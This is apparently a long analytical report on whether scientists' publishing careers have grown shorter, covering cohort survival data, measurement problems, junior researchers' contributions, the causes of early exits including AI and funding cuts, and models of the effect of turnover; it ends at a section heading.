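About 53% of newcomers published nothing after their first calendar year, and this share stayed roughly constant for five decades. Those who did publish after that year had about a 95% chance of continuing each year, almost regardless of career age. Cohorts that started in different years had similar survival curves, except near the end of the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the work with DBLP, a separate computer-science bibliography, and reached similar conclusions, with about 42% of newcomers publishing nothing after their first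 year.

The first-year loss may have stayed constant because two changes cancelled out. Wu and colleagues classed newcomers as "immigrants" if none of their first-year co-authors had published in computer science before. Immigrants made up 91% of newcomers in 1960, when the field hardly existed, and 22% in 2009. Many were probably specialists in other subjects who published once in computer science, so their declining share should have reduced the first-year loss. It did not fall, so newcomers who worked with established computer scientists may have become more likely to stop. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues did not report the two groups' survival separately.

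They also used the database's author identifiers without further correction. If the database split single authors into several at a steady rate, the errors would raise the first-year loss in every decade and make real changes harder to see.

*Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (Biryukov and Dong, 2010) reported that only about 1.4% of authors in DBLP had careers longer than ten years. Because the database was growing fast, many of its authors had entered too recently to have reached ten years. But recent entry cannot explain the whole gap between this figure and the curve that Wu and colleagues fitted to DBLP, which implies that about 44% of authors would pass ten years if given enough time. The two studies probably defined a career differently, and 1.4% is not a sound estimate of a newcomer's chance of lasting a decade.

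### More people become authors

Papers have many more authors than they used to. The average computer science paper on arXiv had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.8 in 2023–2025, according to Li and colleagues. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) followed authors for 25 years after their first paper and found that those who started in the 1950s and 1970s had a few co-authors on average, while those who started in the 1990s had more than 60. Those who started later were also listed first on a smaller share of their papers.

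Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, gives a formula for how coauthorship affects publication lists. If N researchers produce P papers with k authors each, the average researcher can list P × k/N papers. A hundred researchers who produce 100 papers with two authors each will average two papers apiece. If the same 100 papers have five authors each, the average rises to five.

Leibel tested this on more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions, mainly those who started between 1996 and 2015. Later cohorts had longer publication lists than earlier ones, but when Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was stable or falling in all five fields studied. This shows that a place on an author list has come to represent a smaller contribution. It doesn't directly measure how many people leave, because everyone in the main sample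 had published over at least ten years.

This matters for any study that requires a minimum number of papers, such as Kwiek and Szymula's, which included only people with at least two. Someone who helped in a laboratory for two years might have earned one authorship around 2000, too few to be included, but two or three around 2010. The later cohort may therefore include more people with only a slight connection to research. Consistent with this, the later cohort began much larger than the earlier one but was only moderately larger after nine years.

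One possible check is to exclude the largest teams. *All downhill from the PhD?* (2020), a study of how researchers' citation impact changes over a career, left out anyone who had a paper with more than ten authors, because co-authorship in parts of genomics, astrophysics and high-energy physics seemed to be a matter of procedure. Nobody appears to have compared the survival of the 2000 and 2010 cohorts with large teams excluded.

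Theoretical high-energy physics comes close to such a test, because theorists work in far smaller teams than experimenters. Yet twelve-year survival in Sidelmann and Grimstrup's data fell by more than 30 percentage points over half a century. Theorists' teams may have grown too, but technicians and occasional helpers are unlikely to account for a fall of that size.

### Errors in the records

A change of surname or an inconsistently used middle initial, like a change of university, can split one author's work into several falsely short records. Petersen, Jung and colleagues noted the surname and middle-initial problems in *Quantitative and empirical demonstration of the Matthew effect* (2008), a study of how long authors keep publishing in particular journals.

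Such errors can create a decline only if they change over time. Waaijer and colleagues could not determine which way name changes would push their results. The share of women among doctorate recipients rose and women married later, so more of them could change their names after a first paper. But women probably also became less likely to publish under a married name. Databases have also changed. Web of Science did not link authors to their institutions before 2008, so there is less information for identifying people in older papers. This would hide part of a decline if it caused more splitting among older careers, and exaggerate one if it caused more merging.

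Leibel notes that no large dataset identifies the true author of every paper. The best available substitute is to compare databases. Leibel kept only authors whose Scopus and OpenAlex profiles matched one to one, with the same first year and almost the same list of papers. A survival study using this rule could show whether the decline depends on one database's errors.

When researchers move to journals outside a study's list, their careers look shorter. This happens in every period, so it creates a decline only if such moves become more common or if the listed journals publish a shrinking share of the field's papers. A shrinking share is plausible because the number of journals has grown so much, and it probably exaggerates the fall in half-life in the core journals of astronomy, ecology and robotics. It cannot explain the decline in Kwiek and Szymula's data, which did not depend on a list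 of journals.

Their data are more exposed to censoring. Petersen and colleagues addressed this by extending each career by the author's average gap between papers. If an author usually published every three years and the last paper came two years before the data ended, the extended career would run past the end of the data, and the author might well publish again. Boothby and colleagues instead calculated how often authors in each field resumed publishing after gaps of different lengths, and used those rates to adjust their counts.

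Kwiek and Szymula made no such adjustment, but censoring is very unlikely to explain the whole difference in survival between their 2000 and 2010 cohorts. About 84,800 members of the 2010 cohort had stopped publishing by the fifth year. For the cohort to match the 70% survival of the 2000 cohort, about 14,900 of them, or 18%, would have to publish again after at least eight years without a paper. In Wu and colleagues' computer-science data, only about 6% or 7% of authors ever had a gap of more than five years.

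### What survives

Wider authorship is the most serious remaining explanation for the fall between the 2000 and 2010 cohorts, and a small amount of it would be enough to produce the five-year difference. Suppose the 2010 cohort consisted of people just like those in the 2000 cohort, plus extra authors who all stopped publishing within five years. The extra authors would need to make up only 9% of the 2010 cohort, or about 21,000 people, while that cohort was 90,000 larger than the 2000 cohort.

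But the difference was still there in the sixth year, when 9.3% of the remaining members of the 2010 cohort stopped publishing, compared with 6.5% of the 2000 cohort. If extra authors who soon left were the full explanation, it would have disappeared by then. Censoring is a poor explanation for the sixth-year gap too, because the people in the 2010 cohort who stopped had gone seven years without a paper when the data ended. About 30% of them would have to return to bring the two rates level. Wider authorship could still explain the gap if the additional authors tended to stay for six years or more before leaving. Many of them, however, would have had time to complete a doctorate, so they would not be mere helpers on a single project.

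The recent decline therefore looks real, at least for authors with two or more papers in OECD countries. Its safest measure is the fall in five-year survival from 70% to 64%, though an unknown part of that fall comes from a broader group of people becoming authors. None of the contrary studies tests the decline properly, because they have little or no data on the later careers of people who started around 2010.

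The evidence for earlier decades is more divided. Theoretical physicists' careers shortened considerably, but computer scientists' survival curves hardly changed, and short careers became only slightly more common among US doctorate recipients. The fall in half-life from 35 years to five is therefore not a reliable measure of how much sooner trained scientists now leave research.

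## How much of the research do short-career authors do?

A field loses more when authors leave if others cannot easily take over their work. Publication records give a rough idea of how much short-career authors contribute. Authors who publish in only one year hold about a tenth of the places on author lists, while a far smaller group who publish every year hold about a fifth. Records of who did what suggest that junior researchers, including many who later leave, do much of the experimental work and data analysis.

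### The 1% who publish every year

In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) searched Scopus for people who had published every year from 1996 to 2011. Just under 1% of the 15.2 million author identifiers (150,608) met this test. This core appeared on 41.7% of the 25.8 million items from those years, and on 87.1% of the 3,190 items with more than 1,000 citations. Most identifiers (58.2%) had publications in only one year.

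The other 99% included some authors with long careers. A scientist who published for 30 years but skipped 2004 falls outside the core, as does anyone who first published in 1997 or later. When Ioannidis and colleagues required only one item in every two-year period, the core tripled to 465,181 scientists.

Being listed as an author also doesn't show how much of the work someone did. Ioannidis and colleagues credited the core with every item that had at least one core author, however many other people worked on it. Suppose a professor has five doctoral students, and each writes one paper a year with the professor as the only co-author. Counted this way, the professor gets credit for 100% of the group's papers, but so do the students as a group.

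Counting authorships (places on author lists) avoids this double credit. Core authors averaged 122.7 items each and everyone else averaged 4.9, so the core had about 18.5 million of 92 million authorships. For people who published in only one year, the table uses an assumed average of 1.1 authorships each, which is what Price and Gürsey found for transients.

| Years with a publication, 1996–2011 | Share of author identifiers | Approximate share of authorships |
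|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1% | 20% |
| Two to 15 | 41% | 69% |
| One | 58% | 11% |

Most authorships belong to the middle group, which includes both careers of a few years and long careers that had a gap, started before the period or ended after it. Short-career authors must therefore account for more than 11% of authorships, but these figures cannot show how much more.

The 87.1% figure for highly cited items is even harder to interpret, because long author lists could account for part of it. *All downhill from the PhD?* notes that papers with more authors tend to attract more citations, and these papers are also more likely to include a core author by chance. If a fifth of authorships belong to the core and each paper drew its authors at random, about 89% of papers with ten authors would include a core author (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Core authors often write together, so the real share would be lower.

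### Kent Anderson's objections

Kent Anderson, in a 2014 post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, doubted that the study had measured individual scientists. He cited a check at Weill Cornell Medical College that found splitting errors in more than 700 of just over 1,000 Scopus records. The study's count of 15 million authors also seemed hard to reconcile with the World Bank's estimate of about 8.9 million people in research and development. If the World Bank's figure were used as the total, the core would be nearly 2% of scientists.

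Splitting one researcher's papers between two identifiers inflates the number of authors, and it probably makes the 58% figure for authors who published in only one year too high. It also makes the core look smaller, because the researcher may have gaps under both identifiers. The World Bank comparison is weak because it compares the number of people working at one time with everyone who published at any point in 16 years.

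Merging different people into one author record would make the core look larger than it is. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 author identifiers from the core by hand and found that each belonged to one person. Anderson reasonably considered this check weak, because finding no errors in a sample of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

The changing population is a more serious problem. Anderson pointed out that many more people were publishing in 2011 than in 1996, and that some of them had become authors for help that once earned only an acknowledgement. All these newcomers count towards the 15.2 million, but none could have joined the core. In a fairer comparison from the same study, 1.9% of people who published in 1997 but not in 1996 went on to publish every year until 2011, which is double the headline share but still very small.

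Anderson also objected that Scopus mixes research papers with books, patents, editorials and letters, so a senior scientist could fill an empty year by answering a letter. This is partly mistaken, because the version of Scopus used in the study left out books and patents. It did include other kinds of item, but the median core author had 94 items in 16 years, nearly six a year, and would seldom have needed a letter to stay in the core. The objection is stronger for the least productive members. Only 68,221 people published at least two items every year, so more than half of the core had at least one year when they needed a single item to stay in it.

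Anderson confuses papers with authorships in one calculation. Anderson divided the number of papers from the core by the number of core authors and took the result, 71, as their average output. The actual average was 123, because core authors often write papers together and each such paper counts toward the output of every core author on it.

The finding that a small minority publishes every year holds despite these objections, but the 41.7% figure is a poor measure of how much work that minority does.

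### Doctoral students in Quebec

Another approach starts with people whose positions are known to be temporary. *On the shoulders of students?* (Larivière, 2011) matched the names of all 27,393 doctoral students enrolled at Quebec's universities between 2000 and 2007 to papers in Web of Science. Because the database gave only initials, the first match produced 313,367 pairs of students and papers. Automatic and manual checks removed about 90% of them.

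| Field | Students with at least one paper | University papers with a student author |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 63% | about 30% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 40% | about 30% |
| Social sciences | 10% | 19% |
| Arts and humanities | 4% | 13% |

Larivière concluded that students contribute to about a third of the province's output. This figure has the same weakness as the 41.7%, because each author gets credit for the whole paper. Papers with a student had 18.9 authors on average, compared with 9.8 for other papers, mainly because of very large physics collaborations. Some students were therefore among dozens of authors, while others led the work. In an earlier study of a German medical faculty that Larivière cites, students appeared on 28% of papers and were first author on slightly less than half of those.

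The Quebec figures leave out master's students and postdoctoral researchers, so they understate how much research depends on people in temporary positions. They also include students who went on to long careers, and the study does not separate those students' papers from the papers of students who left research. About a third of Quebec's doctoral graduates became professors, according to a 2003 report that Larivière cites, and students who published more during the doctorate also tended to publish more after it.

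### Tasks and career length

*Task specialization across research careers* (Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues, 2020) used published statements of what each author did on 70,694 medical and life-science papers in the PLoS journals. Authors were most likely to perform experiments and analyse data in their first five years, and became less likely to do either with seniority. They became more likely to write the paper and to supply materials or tools until late in their careers. They were most likely to design the experiments between five and 30 years after their first paper.

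Robinson-Garcia and colleagues then trained a statistical model on these statements and used it to predict the tasks of 222,925 authors across 6.2 million papers. They sorted authors into leaders, who mostly design studies and write; specialists, who mostly run experiments and analyse data; and supporting scientists, who do less of everything. Among authors five to 15 years into their careers, 84% of leaders reached the next stage, compared with 30% of specialists and 16% of supporting scientists. But 98% of the scientists who were still publishing 30 years after their first paper had begun as specialists.

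The large gap in survival may come partly from how the sample was built. It included only authors with a PLoS paper between 2006 and 2013, so anyone who started by 1991 had already published for at least 15 years, the threshold for the next stage. The publication data ended in 2017, so nobody who started after 2002 could reach that threshold. If recent entrants were more often specialists or supporting scientists, perhaps because teams had grown, those roles would appear to shorten careers even if they had no effect.

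The model also predicted tasks partly from career age, author position and the number of co-authors, so it cannot detect when a student did work usually done by a professor. The study excluded everyone with fewer than five papers, including transient authors and many other short-career authors. It therefore provides better evidence on who does which tasks than on who leaves, and it doesn't cover the shortest careers.

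Contribution statements are also limited because authors write them about themselves. An assistant professor quoted in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) hoped they would expose cases where students do most of the work without recognition. They can do this only if the team describes its work honestly, and a student may be in a weak position to dispute a supervisor's account.

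### Traces in the writing

*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) uses authors' typing habits, rather than self-reports, to estimate how much of a paper each of them wrote. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define macros, or personal shorthand for symbols and phrases. They tend to reuse these macros from one paper to the next. The method lists the macros in each author's earlier papers, looks for them in a joint paper, and divides credit for the writing according to how many it finds. In one 2012 paper, it traced 40 macros to one author and eight to the other, so it credited them with five-sixths and one-sixth of the writing.

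Across 411,808 papers, first authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors concentrated on the introduction and discussion. Author position is a rough guide to seniority, since *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) found that researchers are relatively likely to be first author early in their careers and last author later. This division of sections therefore agrees with the PLoS statements, in which junior authors do more of the technical work.

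Yang and colleagues compared their results with about 1,270 contribution statements. Of the people their method identified as writers, 88% were also listed as writers in the statements, but the method found only 69% of the listed writers. They also compared their estimates with the full editing histories of two papers. The correlation was moderate (0.50) and could have been due to chance.

The method is poorly suited to studying short careers because it relies on tracing macros from an author's earlier papers. A transient author has no earlier papers, so they receive no credit even for writing the whole paper. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias against junior authors with few earlier papers. The method also detects only writing, so it may miss the work of a student who spent two years collecting data.

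### Are their papers less cited or more original?

Papers by authors who publish only once attract relatively few citations. *All downhill from the PhD?* compared US authors who published a single article with those whose careers lasted six years, ten years or at least 16 years. The single articles were cited less than the US average for their field and year, but the other three groups, including people who left after six years, all started with work cited more than average. The six-year group was unusually productive, because the study required at least five articles from everyone except the single-article authors.

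The study did not adjust for who the co-authors were. One-time authors also have no later papers that could cite their first, and a poor reception may persuade someone to stop publishing. Larivière found that Quebec papers with doctoral students among the authors were cited less than others in health, the social sciences and the humanities, but more in the natural sciences and engineering. So junior authors do not reliably lower a paper's citations.

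Originality shows a different pattern. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied 29 million papers and counted the share of each paper's authors who had never published before. They measured originality with the disruption score,

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C),

where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If the three numbers are 30, 10 and 60, the score is 0.2. A high score means that later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point.

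Teams with more beginners had higher scores in every decade and discipline, although they received fewer citations overall. This held whether the beginners' co-authors were early-career or senior. Among teams with the same share of beginners, those whose other members had a more disruptive record produced more disruptive papers.

The correlation of 0.11 is weak, with the share of beginners accounting for about 1% of the variation in disruption. Some of the correlation may come from bad records. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets a disruption score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, and authors on badly recorded papers may look like beginners if the database has not linked their earlier work. But Kamal and Baten found a similar pattern with a second measure, based on unusual combinations of cited journals, which is less affected by these errors. *The critical role of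 fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (2020) also reports more disruptive work from teams with a lower average career age, even after separating teams of new collaborators from established ones.

However, beginners include people who go on to long careers as well as short-career authors. A direct test would compare the papers a senior scientist wrote with juniors who soon left to the papers the same scientist wrote with juniors who stayed. None of these studies made this comparison.

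Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, came closest to controlling for who the researchers were. They used 89,575 contribution statements to separate authors who led the research from those who supported it, then predicted these roles for 16.4 million papers. The same person, in a team of the same size, tended to produce more novel work when a larger share of the team had leading roles. The result held after they adjusted for the average and spread of career ages, which suggests that junior authors' roles matter as well as their number. But the predictions relied partly on each author's experience and past citations, so the model may sometimes have misclassified well-known supporting authors as leaders and newcomers who led the work as supporters.

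## Why do so many authors stop after a few years?

Most people who train in university research cannot stay in it, because professors train far more scientists than there are permanent posts. But this shortage does not fully explain why careers have become shorter, since even among scientists who earned US doctorates in the early 1970s, more than half had no academic post 10 to 12 years later. Larger teams, being judged on recent papers, and good jobs elsewhere probably all contribute. Since 2025, funding cuts and AI have also led many young researchers to doubt that they will stay.

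### Too few permanent posts

*Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson, 2013) treats professors as a population that reproduces by training PhDs. The "reproductive number", R₀, is the number of new PhDs a professor graduates over a career, which averages 7.8 in US engineering. If the number of academic posts stays the same, only one of those 7.8 graduates can replace the professor, so 12.8% of graduates (1 ÷ 7.8) can get an academic post.

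Suppose a country has 1,000 engineering professors who each work for 30 years and graduate 7.8 PhDs in that time. Each year, about 33 professors retire and 260 students earn PhDs, so 227 graduates have to find other work. Hiring those 227 as professors too would require 23% more posts in a single year, and the new professors would then train students of their own. If the number of posts grew by 2% a year, the 20 extra openings at first would raise the share of graduates who get one to about 20%.

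A post in Discover magazine objected that this approach assumes every graduate wants to be a professor. Some choose to leave, so a healthy system would have an R₀ above one, perhaps far above. To judge how excessive 7.8 is, we would need to know how many graduates choose to leave, and Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues mentioned this problem but did not estimate the number.

People can also keep publishing without a professorship. Of the scientists in OECD countries who first published in 2010, 42% were still publishing nine years later, while only 12.8% of US engineering graduates could expect a professorship. The two groups differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that many authors keep publishing in other jobs.

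*The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science* (Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for what US graduates went on to do. The figures come from a government survey that follows people with science, engineering and health doctorates until the age of 76. A tenure-track post can lead to a permanent position, known as tenure. The last row of the table covers the remaining graduates.

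| Position 10–12 years after the PhD | Graduated 1969–74 | Graduated 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track post | 39.6% | 27.1% |
| Other academic post | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| No academic post | 53.0% | 58.5% |

The share in tenured or tenure-track posts fell by 12.5 percentage points, but the share in other academic posts, such as postdoctoral and lecturing jobs, rose by seven. So the decline in tenured and tenure-track posts pushed more people into less secure academic work than out of academia. In the life sciences, the tenure-track share fell by 15 points and many more people left academia, while in some other fields the share who left fell slightly.

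### Larger teams and temporary specialists

The sociologist John Walsh, who co-wrote the 2018 study of astronomy, ecology and robotics, thinks large teams have changed the kind of scientist universities need. *The bureaucratization of science* (Walsh and Lee, 2015) used a survey of research projects to show that larger groups are organised more like small firms, in that they divide up the work, standardise procedures and have more levels of management. The effect of each additional member shrinks as the group grows.

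Lee and Walsh argue in *Rethinking Science as a Vocation*, an undated set of slides, that this creates both a demand for supporting scientists and a supply of them. A large team needs people who can do one job well, such as operating an electron microscope, so it trains its students for that job. Those students may never learn to run a whole project, which leaves them dependent on other people's teams for work. Universities have few permanent positions for them because, as Walsh told Georgia Tech, they still hire and promote as if a laboratory were a professor and some graduate students.

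The survey of projects did not follow anyone's career, so it cannot show that specialists leave sooner. Andalón and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing 217 fields, in which the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.8 in 1970 to 3.6 in 2004. They used the average team size in each graduate's field, not the size of the graduate's own teams, because scientists compete for posts. They compared this competition to an exam graded on a curve, where a student who studies more than the others does better, but the average grade stays the same if everyone studies more.

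Each additional author per paper in a field was associated with a 25% lower chance of getting a tenure-track post and a 28% lower chance of tenure. Andalón and colleagues think this is because committees find it harder to tell what a junior member of a large team contributed, and so favour established scientists. Walsh's explanation is instead that teams need fewer people who can lead. Both explanations predict fewer permanent posts for young scientists, so the result is not evidence for one over the other.

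Team size had no statistically significant effect on whether men left academia. Women were about 6% more likely to leave for each additional author, and graduates overall were 6% more likely to take a job outside their scientific field. Larger teams therefore seem to explain the growth of temporary posts better than they explain early exits, although people in some of those posts may well stop publishing.

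The estimate may also be too large. A 25% reduction for each added author, compounded over a rise of 1.8 authors, comes to about 40%, but the share of graduates in tenured or tenure-track posts fell by only about a third. Team size would then account for more than the whole decline, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes in the same fields. Andalón and colleagues checked one such change, the end of mandatory retirement for US academics in 1994, which let senior professors keep their posts for longer. The effect of team size was larger before 1994 than afterwards, so this change cannot be the cause.

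More research money does not necessarily create more permanent posts. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, and after a three-year lag, the average biomedical team grew by about half a person more than teams in other sciences.

### Chance and the value of recent papers

Short contracts may end careers through bad luck. Petersen and Riccaboni (2012), in *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career*, simulated 1,000 scientists with equal ability over 100 periods. In each period, the model gives out 1,000 papers, one at a time. A scientist's chance of getting the next paper is proportional to a score for past output:

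score = n₁e⁻ᶜ + n₂e⁻²ᶜ + n₃e⁻³ᶜ + …

Here n₁ is the number of papers in the previous period, n₂ the number in the period before that, and so on. The constant c sets how quickly old papers lose their value. If c is 0, all past papers count equally, which Petersen and Riccaboni compare to a system with tenure. If c is 1, a paper loses 63% of its value every period, which they compare to a system with short contracts. A career ends with the scientist's last paper.

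When c is 1, a scientist with an average score can expect one paper in the next period. Papers arrive at random, so there is a 37% chance of getting none. After an empty period, the score drops by 63%, the scientist can expect 0.37 papers, and the chance of another empty period rises to 69%. After two empty periods, the chance of a third is 87%. When c is 0, a scientist who had a paper in each of ten periods and then an empty one can still expect about 0.9 papers in the next.

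The table gives the period by which different shares of careers had ended.

| Value that a paper loses each period | 10% of careers | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 94 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| About 10% (c = 0.1) | 20 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| 63% (c = 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Nearly all (c = 10) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

When only recent papers count, half of all careers end in the first 5% of the available time, and a few lucky scientists get most of the papers. Petersen and Riccaboni found that stronger competition has a similar effect. When a scientist with twice the score gets more than twice the papers, many careers end early even if old papers keep most of their value.

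The model shows that chance could end many careers even if scientists were equally talented, but it doesn't show that this happens in real careers. It doesn't include contracts, only a rule for how much old papers count. That is separate from contract length, since a university could employ people for two years at a time and still judge them on their whole record. The model also fixes the total number of papers, so one scientist can publish more only if another publishes less.

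Petersen and Riccaboni supported the model with data on 300 physicists. Of these, 200 had published in a leading journal, including the 100 most cited in the database, and the other 100 were assistant professors at top US departments. None had left early, so the data cannot be used to test the model's predictions about people who do. If a period lasts about a year, real careers seem to fall between the second and third rows of the table. Half of the scientists who first published in 2000 had stopped within 11 years, compared with five years in the model when c is 1.

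### Long careers on short contracts

Some researchers have long careers on short contracts. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022) reports that 34% of research staff at UK universities have been on temporary contracts for more than ten years, and that 13% have been on them that long at their current university. UK employers must make a contract open-ended after four years, but the new contract can still be set to end when a grant does.

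The 34% is a share of the people employed at one time, so it overstates a newcomer's chance of staying that long. Suppose a university hires ten researchers every year, of whom nine leave after three years and one stays for 30. At any time it will have 57 researchers, and 20 of them (35%) will have been there for more than ten years, even though only one in ten newcomers stays that long. The UK figure is therefore compatible with most contract researchers having short careers.

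Menard, who is also a long-term contract researcher, interviewed 24 people at one UK university who had spent at least eight years in such jobs. Twelve had tried to become lecturers, and three had succeeded. Some others had never planned their careers, and some had chosen to do research without teaching and accepted the insecurity. In the UK, 38% of researchers want a research-only position, but Menard and Shinton knew of only one university there with a career path for it.

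People in these jobs can publish for decades without leading a project, because funders generally don't let fixed-term staff hold grants. In *The systemic marginalisation of long-term casualised researchers in UK higher education* (2025), half of about 180 long-term researchers blamed poor management by the professors they worked for. Some had written grant applications for which a professor took the intellectual credit. But these researchers had all stayed, and people who left might give different reasons.

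Limiting how long people can spend on temporary contracts could even shorten careers. In Germany, researchers can stay on fixed-term contracts for six years, after which a university must offer them a permanent post or let them go. If it has none to offer, the rule turns a long insecure career into a short one. German women in medicine have shorter publishing careers than Polish women in medicine, but the rule may not be the reason. German medical students often appear on papers, and many of them probably never meant to become researchers.

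### Researchers between disciplines

Appraisal may also work against people whose research does not fit into one discipline. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, used the mix of disciplines in biomedical PhDs' reference lists to measure how interdisciplinary they were. If each group stopped publishing at a constant rate, the half-lives imply that about 8% of the most interdisciplinary 1% stopped each year, compared with about 3% of those whose early work was moderately interdisciplinary.

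Berkes and colleagues attribute the difference to obstacles early in the career rather than to poor work, because they found that interdisciplinary research tends to have a high impact. *Research institutions tout the value of scholarship that crosses disciplines*, an article by Weinberg, Berkes and colleagues for a general audience, puts this more strongly in its headline, which states that academia "pushes interdisciplinary researchers out". One possible reason is that biology and computer science departments, for example, may both struggle to judge a candidate who splits their work between the two fields.

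Researchers who started out highly interdisciplinary also became less so over time, which Berkes and colleagues suggest may be a response to career difficulties. This is weaker evidence than the early exits, because people with an extreme score on almost any measure tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without pressure to change. Researchers who started out in a single discipline became more interdisciplinary, as one would expect if this were happening.

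Having few papers may also help explain the early exits, because an author with only one or two can easily get an extreme score, and authors with few early papers tend to stop sooner whatever their score. Either way, the top 1% is only about 1,500 people, far too few to account for the general shortening of careers.

### Better jobs elsewhere

Some researchers leave because they prefer other work. Walsh mentioned teaching, research administration and industrial research, which use the skills of a PhD but don't require publishing papers. But Milojević and colleagues could not determine where people went after they stopped publishing.

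The US survey shows that leaving academia is not new. The share of graduates without an academic post after 10 to 12 years was already above half, and it rose by only 5.5 percentage points in about three decades. Andalón and colleagues counted people as leaving science only if they took a job outside the field of their degree. By that measure, a chemist who works for a drug company is still in science, whether running experiments or managing a factory. It is therefore much less clear how many leavers still do research than how many people leave universities.

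Outside jobs seem to be part of the reason, since turnover is high in fields with close ties to industry, such as chemistry and engineering. These jobs may also benefit the academics who stay. In computer science, the share of academics with tenure rose from 45.5% in 1997 to 57.1% in 2013, while the share across all fields fell from 53% to 47%. One possible reason is that technology companies hired many of the people who would otherwise have competed for posts, although growing numbers of students could also have raised the share.

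It is hard to tell from a researcher's next job why they left. Someone who moves to a company after three years of failed applications looks the same in the data as someone who never wanted to be a professor. Asking people about their plans before they leave can help, especially if their circumstances have just changed.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in US biomedicine shortly after the government began major changes to science funding in early 2025. The government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants, and the success rate for applications to the National Cancer Institute fell from about one in ten to one in 25. Barely half of the respondents said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. People's taste for academic work is unlikely to have changed that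 much in six months, so most of the drop probably reflects worse prospects in academia rather than better ones outside it. But these are intentions, and some respondents who expect to leave will stay.

### AI and the prospects of junior scientists

AI could help individual junior scientists while reducing the number that teams need. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Most of their evidence concerns machine-learning methods that predate today's chatbots. They also followed 2.3 million scientists who had not yet led a research project. Those who used AI had a 45% chance of later leading one, compared with about 40% for the others. They could also expect to do so sooner, after 7.3 years instead of 8.7, and were less likely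 to leave academia.

The difference in the chance of leading a project was statistically weak, passing even a lenient test in only four of the six disciplines. It may also have causes other than AI. Students who learn machine learning early may work in richer laboratories, and someone who quits after a year has had little time to start using AI, so AI users could look more persistent than they are.

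Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31% fewer than the 2.89 in other teams, but only 11% fewer established scientists. If all teams changed in this way, science would need 45% more teams to have places for the same number of junior scientists. As in an exam graded on a curve, an advantage over colleagues who do not use AI disappears once everyone uses it.

More recent systems can do much of the work that young mathematicians train for. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 70% said they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a couple of months earlier. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems in mathematics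 and theoretical computer science.

Respondents gave several reasons in their written answers. One feared that universities would spend $2,000 on AI for a professor instead of $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher. Another expected employers to demand dozens of papers from each candidate, and a third did not enjoy doing mathematics with as much AI as possible. One was considering a move into AI safety. However, one thought demand for mathematicians was as likely to rise as to fall, because the field would need more people to keep up with what AI produces.

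The 70% figure is a poor guide to how many will leave. Brandenberger et al. distributed the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and do not present it as rigorous data collection. People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also reported only the direction of the change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 78% counts the same as one who has decided to quit. Publication records will take years to show how many left. Under the four-year wait used for the OECD cohorts, a mathematician whose last paper appears in 2026 will not count as having stopped until the records run to the end of 2030.

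## How could turnover help or harm the growth of knowledge?

Researchers who leave after a few years take their training and unwritten know-how with them, but their replacements may bring ideas that the field lacks. In formal models, the loss is greatest when training takes up much of a career and when know-how passes only from person to person. Turnover can improve shared knowledge in these models when people quickly adopt their colleagues' beliefs, because newcomers are then almost the only ones who disagree. Most of the models describe firms or prehistoric societies, so they apply to research only as far as research fits their assumptions.

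### The cost of training

If a researcher trains for c years of a career lasting L years, and produces nothing until the training is over, the productive share of the career is

(L − c) / L.

| Years of training | Five-year career | Ten-year career | Twenty-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 80% |

If training takes two years, it leaves 60% of a five-year career for productive work, compared with 90% of a twenty-year career. If training takes four years, those shares fall to 20% and 80%, so longer training reduces the productive share of short careers most.

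A few long careers can make up for many short ones. Suppose again that nine of every ten recruits to a university leave after three years and one stays for 30. Together the ten work for 57 years and spend 20 of those years training, so 65% of their time is productive. If all ten left after three years, the share would be 33%.

The formula assumes that trainees produce nothing, but in research they do much of the experimental work. If a trainee is half as productive as a trained researcher, a five-year career with two years of training loses 20% of its potential output, rather than the 40% the formula gives. The formula is more realistic for designing studies, which researchers more often do later in their careers.

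### The burden of knowledge

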